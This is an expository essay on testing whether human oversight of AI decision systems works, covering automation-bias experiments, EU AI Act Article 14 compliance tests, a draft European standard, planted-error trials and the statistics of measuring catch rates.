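A fact-checker can test an AI's claim by reading the documents behind it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 208 people saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and two documents they could open on the same screen. They could use the verdict or ask for more research. The AI was wrong about half of the claims.

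People relied on 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and adding written explanations did not significantly change either rate. They nearly always looked at the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies where people had to follow links to outside websites, only 10% to 28% clicked on them. Putting the sources next to the answer may therefore be an easy way to get more people to check them, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

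Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. Without them, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had explanations. Reading less saves time if the explanation describes the documents accurately, but the overseer has to rely on it for whatever she doesn't read.

Everyone in the experiment had access to the documents, so the experiment could not measure how much the documents reduced overreliance. The researchers also chose short documents and told people to treat them as reasonably reliable. Real sources may be long, wrong or selected to support one side. Some participants judged a document by whether it contained statistics, which a misleading source can easily include.

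### Limits that no explanation removes

Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct it. Green argues that it is harder for people to judge an algorithm's prediction than to make their own. Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it.

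Overseers also have little power over the decisions that cause most of the harm. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system falsely matched his face. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the detective and commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Lack of time also limits oversight, and a better list of reasons would not have given the clerks in Polish job centres more minutes for each case.

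The maze experiments partly answer Green by showing that a solution can be much easier to check than to find. But Green focuses mostly on predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and these are among the hardest outputs to check.

A stronger reply is that an overseer can be less accurate than the system overall and still have information the system lacks. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, for example, had heard the caller's allegations. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study but cites contrary evidence, including that American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and made racial disparities worse. Overseers also don't have to be the staff whom the system outperforms. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* notes that organisations can use specialists trained to detect AI failures.

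Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as one layer of a larger safety system, which an organisation can divide among several people and levels of management. They accept that oversight cannot address every risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly calls oversight "an organisational design problem before it is an interface one". For example, a hospital can give nurses more time and let them overrule the score without asking a consultant.

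This answers the claim that oversight must fail, but much of Green's case still holds, because the hospital has to make those changes and the nurse cannot. Green does not want to remove humans from decisions, and he expects that cognitive forcing and similar designs could help somewhat. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get approval before using it.

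Green's remaining objection applies even to a perfect overseer. Such an overseer could correct every false match from a facial recognition system, but could not decide whether the police should use it to watch the public. By making the system more accurate, the overseer might make it harder for critics to stop its use.

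## How can a provider show that human oversight works?

Most organisations would struggle to meet Green's demand for evidence that oversight works, because they could prove only that they have equipped the overseer. They can show an inspector the manual, the training slides and the on-screen explanations, but not how many wrong outputs the overseer catches. Given the experiments on explanations, we can't assume that providing these materials ensures that the overseer will catch wrong outputs.

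The distinction also matters in law. As Baum and Laux read it, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions depends on whether a human was present in the decision chain, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight. A staff rota can prove that someone was present, but an organisation needs measurements to prove that oversight was effective. Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness as making harm less likely and less severe. Serious harm is usually too rare to measure in a test, so testers have to use caught errors as a proxy.

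### From checklists to experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes possible tests ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist turns Article 14 into items for an auditor to tick, such as whether someone has told the overseer about her tendency to overtrust AI, whether she has had training on the system's limits, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a tick shows only that the training took place. The list is also never finished, because an auditor could always add another item about the overseer's skills or the length of her shift.

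*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) provides a detailed set of questions for hiring systems. One is what information the overseer gets to reduce automation bias, such as predictions, confidence scores or explanations. A company could answer just "explanations", even though explanations led people to accept more wrong answers in several experiments.

In an experiment, overseers supervise the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, such as two kinds of explanation. Langer and colleagues warn that these experiments require training in psychology or human-computer interaction, that results from one workplace may not hold in another, and that reliable conclusions often require several studies.

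Regulators have suggested some tests. *Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends logging reviewers' overrides and testing the review process on a sample of decisions. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information and checks whether the reviewer disagrees. A non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), includes a self-assessment questionnaire and lists "forced error" as a way to raise overseers' awareness.

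| Test | What it can show | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Whether the measures exist | Low | Cannot show whether they work |
| Log of overrides | How often overseers disagree with the system | Low | Does not show which outputs were wrong |
| Mystery shopping | Whether overseers catch particular planted errors | Moderate | Usually covers few cases |
| Monitored trial | What share of errors overseers catch | High | Cannot show what helped them |
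| Controlled experiment | Whether an explanation or other measure helps | Highest | May not apply elsewhere or after an update |

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. I doubt this is the right trigger, because a checklist is most misleading when every item is clearly ticked, and under this rule nobody would then run the experiment. It would be better to decide by how much harm a missed error could do.

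Some requirements are hard to test by any method because people disagree about what counts as an error. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards, small businesses can't tell whether they comply, and almost any arrangement could pass as compliant because its designers can justify it afterwards.

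### The draft European standard

A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, may eventually settle how much testing providers have to do. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 for comment until 7 October. DIN sells the full text from €105.20, but BSI, the British standards body, has a page where people can read the draft to comment on it.

DIN's public contents page shows that the draft covers testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it, which goes further than a typical checklist. The draft also covers support for interpreting outputs and training material for overseers. It sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event.

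Another section covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. An example would be a system that blocks suspicious card payments in a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to check each one. A reviewer could still look at the blocked payments the next day and have the threshold changed, but that would be too late to help a customer whose petrol payment was wrongly blocked.

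The draft's headings for awareness of automation bias, testing for it, and support for interpreting outputs all fall on the same page, so the part on testing is less than a page long. That leaves little room to specify how many errors a provider must plant or how many its overseers must catch.

The comment period has ended, but DIN still lists the document as a draft, so following it does not yet give a provider a legal presumption of compliance. The first AI Act standard to give that presumption was EN 18286 on quality management, which the Commission announced on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. An earlier draft of that standard, CEN/CLC JTC 21's *prEN 18286* (2025), lists real-world tests of whether risk controls work as one possible way to verify control of risks to fundamental rights. It also lists consultation and expert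 review, and a provider short of money would probably choose consultation.

An international draft from ISO/IEC (2025) also offers guidance on human oversight. Outsiders may find it hard to follow how the European rules are developed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman asked the Commission in November for more transparency about the process.

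### How to run a sound test

Suppose the provider of the patient risk score wants to show that nurses catch its mistakes. A convincing test would have seven steps:

1. **Set the pass mark.** The provider writes down the share of errors that nurses must catch, the share of right scores they may wrongly reject, and the statistical method. Otherwise it can choose whichever method gives a pass.
2. **Collect realistic cases.** Records of past patients are useful because the tester knows what happened to them. But a nurse with only a record cannot see that the patient is breathing calmly, so the test should include some simulated bedside cases.
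3. **Plant errors at a realistic rate.** The best ones are mistakes the system has really made, because invented ones may be too obvious. The tester should report faulty inputs separately from bad predictions, because overseers who spot one may miss the other.
4. **Use real overseers under normal conditions.** They should have the same training, workload and interruptions as on the ward.
5. **Include a comparison group.** The tester assigns nurses at random to see the score with or without its explanation and keeps everything else the same.
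6. **Count caught errors and false alarms separately.** A nurse who rejects every score catches every error.
7. **Repeat the test after updates.** An update can move the error boundary. A large change of staff is also a reason to repeat the test.

When providers test human oversight, they should take particular care to give overseers only as much time as they would have in real use, because having more time changes the task. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, groups of experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

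It is less clear who should run the test. The provider designs the screen, but the hospital chooses the nurses and decides how many patients each one has. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe the division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers as asymmetric. The provider could run the full experiment, and each hospital could then repeat a small part of it with its own staff.

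### What 45 caught errors out of 50 prove

Suppose the nurses judge 500 cases, 50 of which contain a planted wrong score. They reject 45 of the 50 wrong scores and 45 of the 450 right ones. They have caught 90% of the errors in this test, and the provider wants to claim that nurses catch at least 80%.

With only 50 errors, luck could account for much of that margin. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Its limits are:

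(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. It includes rates below 80%, so the test does not establish the provider's claim.

| Errors caught | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
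| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 46 of 50 | 92% | 81% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

One more catch would have changed the verdict, and so would using a one-sided 95% interval, which starts at about 81%. The provider could argue for this interval on the grounds that it only cares about the lower limit. That is a respectable choice if the provider makes it before the test, but not after seeing the result.

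The formula also assumes that the 50 results are independent. Suppose five nurses each judged the same ten errors, and all missed the same one. They would have caught 45 of 50, but the provider would have learned about only ten errors, so the first row of the table would be a better guide to how many kinds of error nurses can spot.

Showing that the explanation helped is even harder. If nurses without it caught 42 of 50 errors, the explanation would seem to add 6 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −7 to +19. The tester would need about 490 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point difference.

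The nurses corrected 45 errors, but their false alarms made 45 correct scores wrong, so the total number of mistakes did not change. They may still have made patients safer if a missed deterioration is worse than an unnecessary check. The provider should explain this and examine the five errors the nurses missed, because those might be the ones that would have killed someone.

### Why the rate will probably be lower in real use

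In this test, one score in ten was wrong. At that rate, a test with 50 errors needs 500 cases, but if the real rate is one in 100, a realistic test needs 5,000. At two minutes per case, the realistic test would take about 167 hours of nurses' time instead of 17, so testers will be tempted to plant errors more often than they really occur.

Nurses who see more errors also catch a larger share of them. Signal detection theory explains part of this. When one score in ten is wrong, the odds that a score is right are 9 to 1. When one in 100 is wrong, the odds are 99 to 1, so a nurse who adjusts fully to the lower error rate will want evidence eleven times as strong before she rejects a score. On the theory's standard assumptions, a nurse who caught 90% of errors in the test and wrongly rejected 10% of correct scores would catch only about 64% of errors at the lower rate, and would wrongly reject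 just over 1% of correct scores.

Her ability has not changed, and her new reluctance to reject scores is sensible. If she applied her old standard to 10,000 patients, she would catch 90 wrong scores but reject 990 right ones. However, she now misses 36 errors instead of 10, and the provider's report still gives a catch rate of 90%.

Boredom probably makes this worse. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and a short test includes no such periods. Nurses who know they are being tested also have a reason to look harder.

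A hospital could get a more accurate figure by mixing a few fictional patients into the ordinary workload over several months and revealing each one as soon as the nurse has decided. The planted errors would also keep nurses alert, because the nurses would see more errors than the system makes by itself. That is a good reason to keep planting them, but the measured rate would apply only while the hospital does so.

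### Oversight in name only

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accuse companies and commentators of using the phrase "human in the loop" much as polluters use greenwashing. The phrase reassures people but doesn't specify what the human does. It suits a remotely controlled robot, which sends sensor data to an operator and receives motor commands in return. They argue that automated decision systems have no comparable loop.

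Organisations have reasons to keep the human overseer's role vague. Some GDPR protections apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a human who does very little may still help an organisation avoid them. Wilson and colleagues also quote Green's argument that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". When the system fails, there is a person to blame, like the detective in Detroit. Gaube and colleagues likewise say that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

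The charge does not fit every case, since the clinicians who read knee scans caught about two thirds of the AI's errors. Wilson and colleagues rely partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled results, which measure overall performance rather than caught errors. But Wilson and colleagues' advice to ask what effect the human has, and whether anyone has evidence for it, is sound. A provider with no such evidence should assume in its risk assessment that overseers will catch no errors.

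The framework by Gaube and colleagues partly addresses this problem. It grew out of a 2025 research seminar described in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026). The framework divides oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct single outputs in real time, a developer might watch for declining accuracy over months and retrain the model, and a compliance officer might enforce legal and contractual duties. For each layer, a template records who monitors what, when they should step in, and whether they have the authority to do so.

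Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other, which an organisation can fix before anyone gets hurt or blamed. But the exercise showed only that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, and a company could fill it in without thinking, as with any checklist.

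Baum and Laux instead think that a well-designed arrangement in which someone watches the system and can step in may protect people better than requiring someone to approve every decision. Overseers would also not have to attempt the hopeless task of checking everything, but they would depend much more on the alerts and samples they see, so a tester would have to plant errors that trigger no alert.

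The layers also affect how an organisation responds to a bad test result. If every nurse misses the same planted error, retraining them all is unlikely to help. The hospital can instead restrict the score's use for such patients and ask the provider to fix it.
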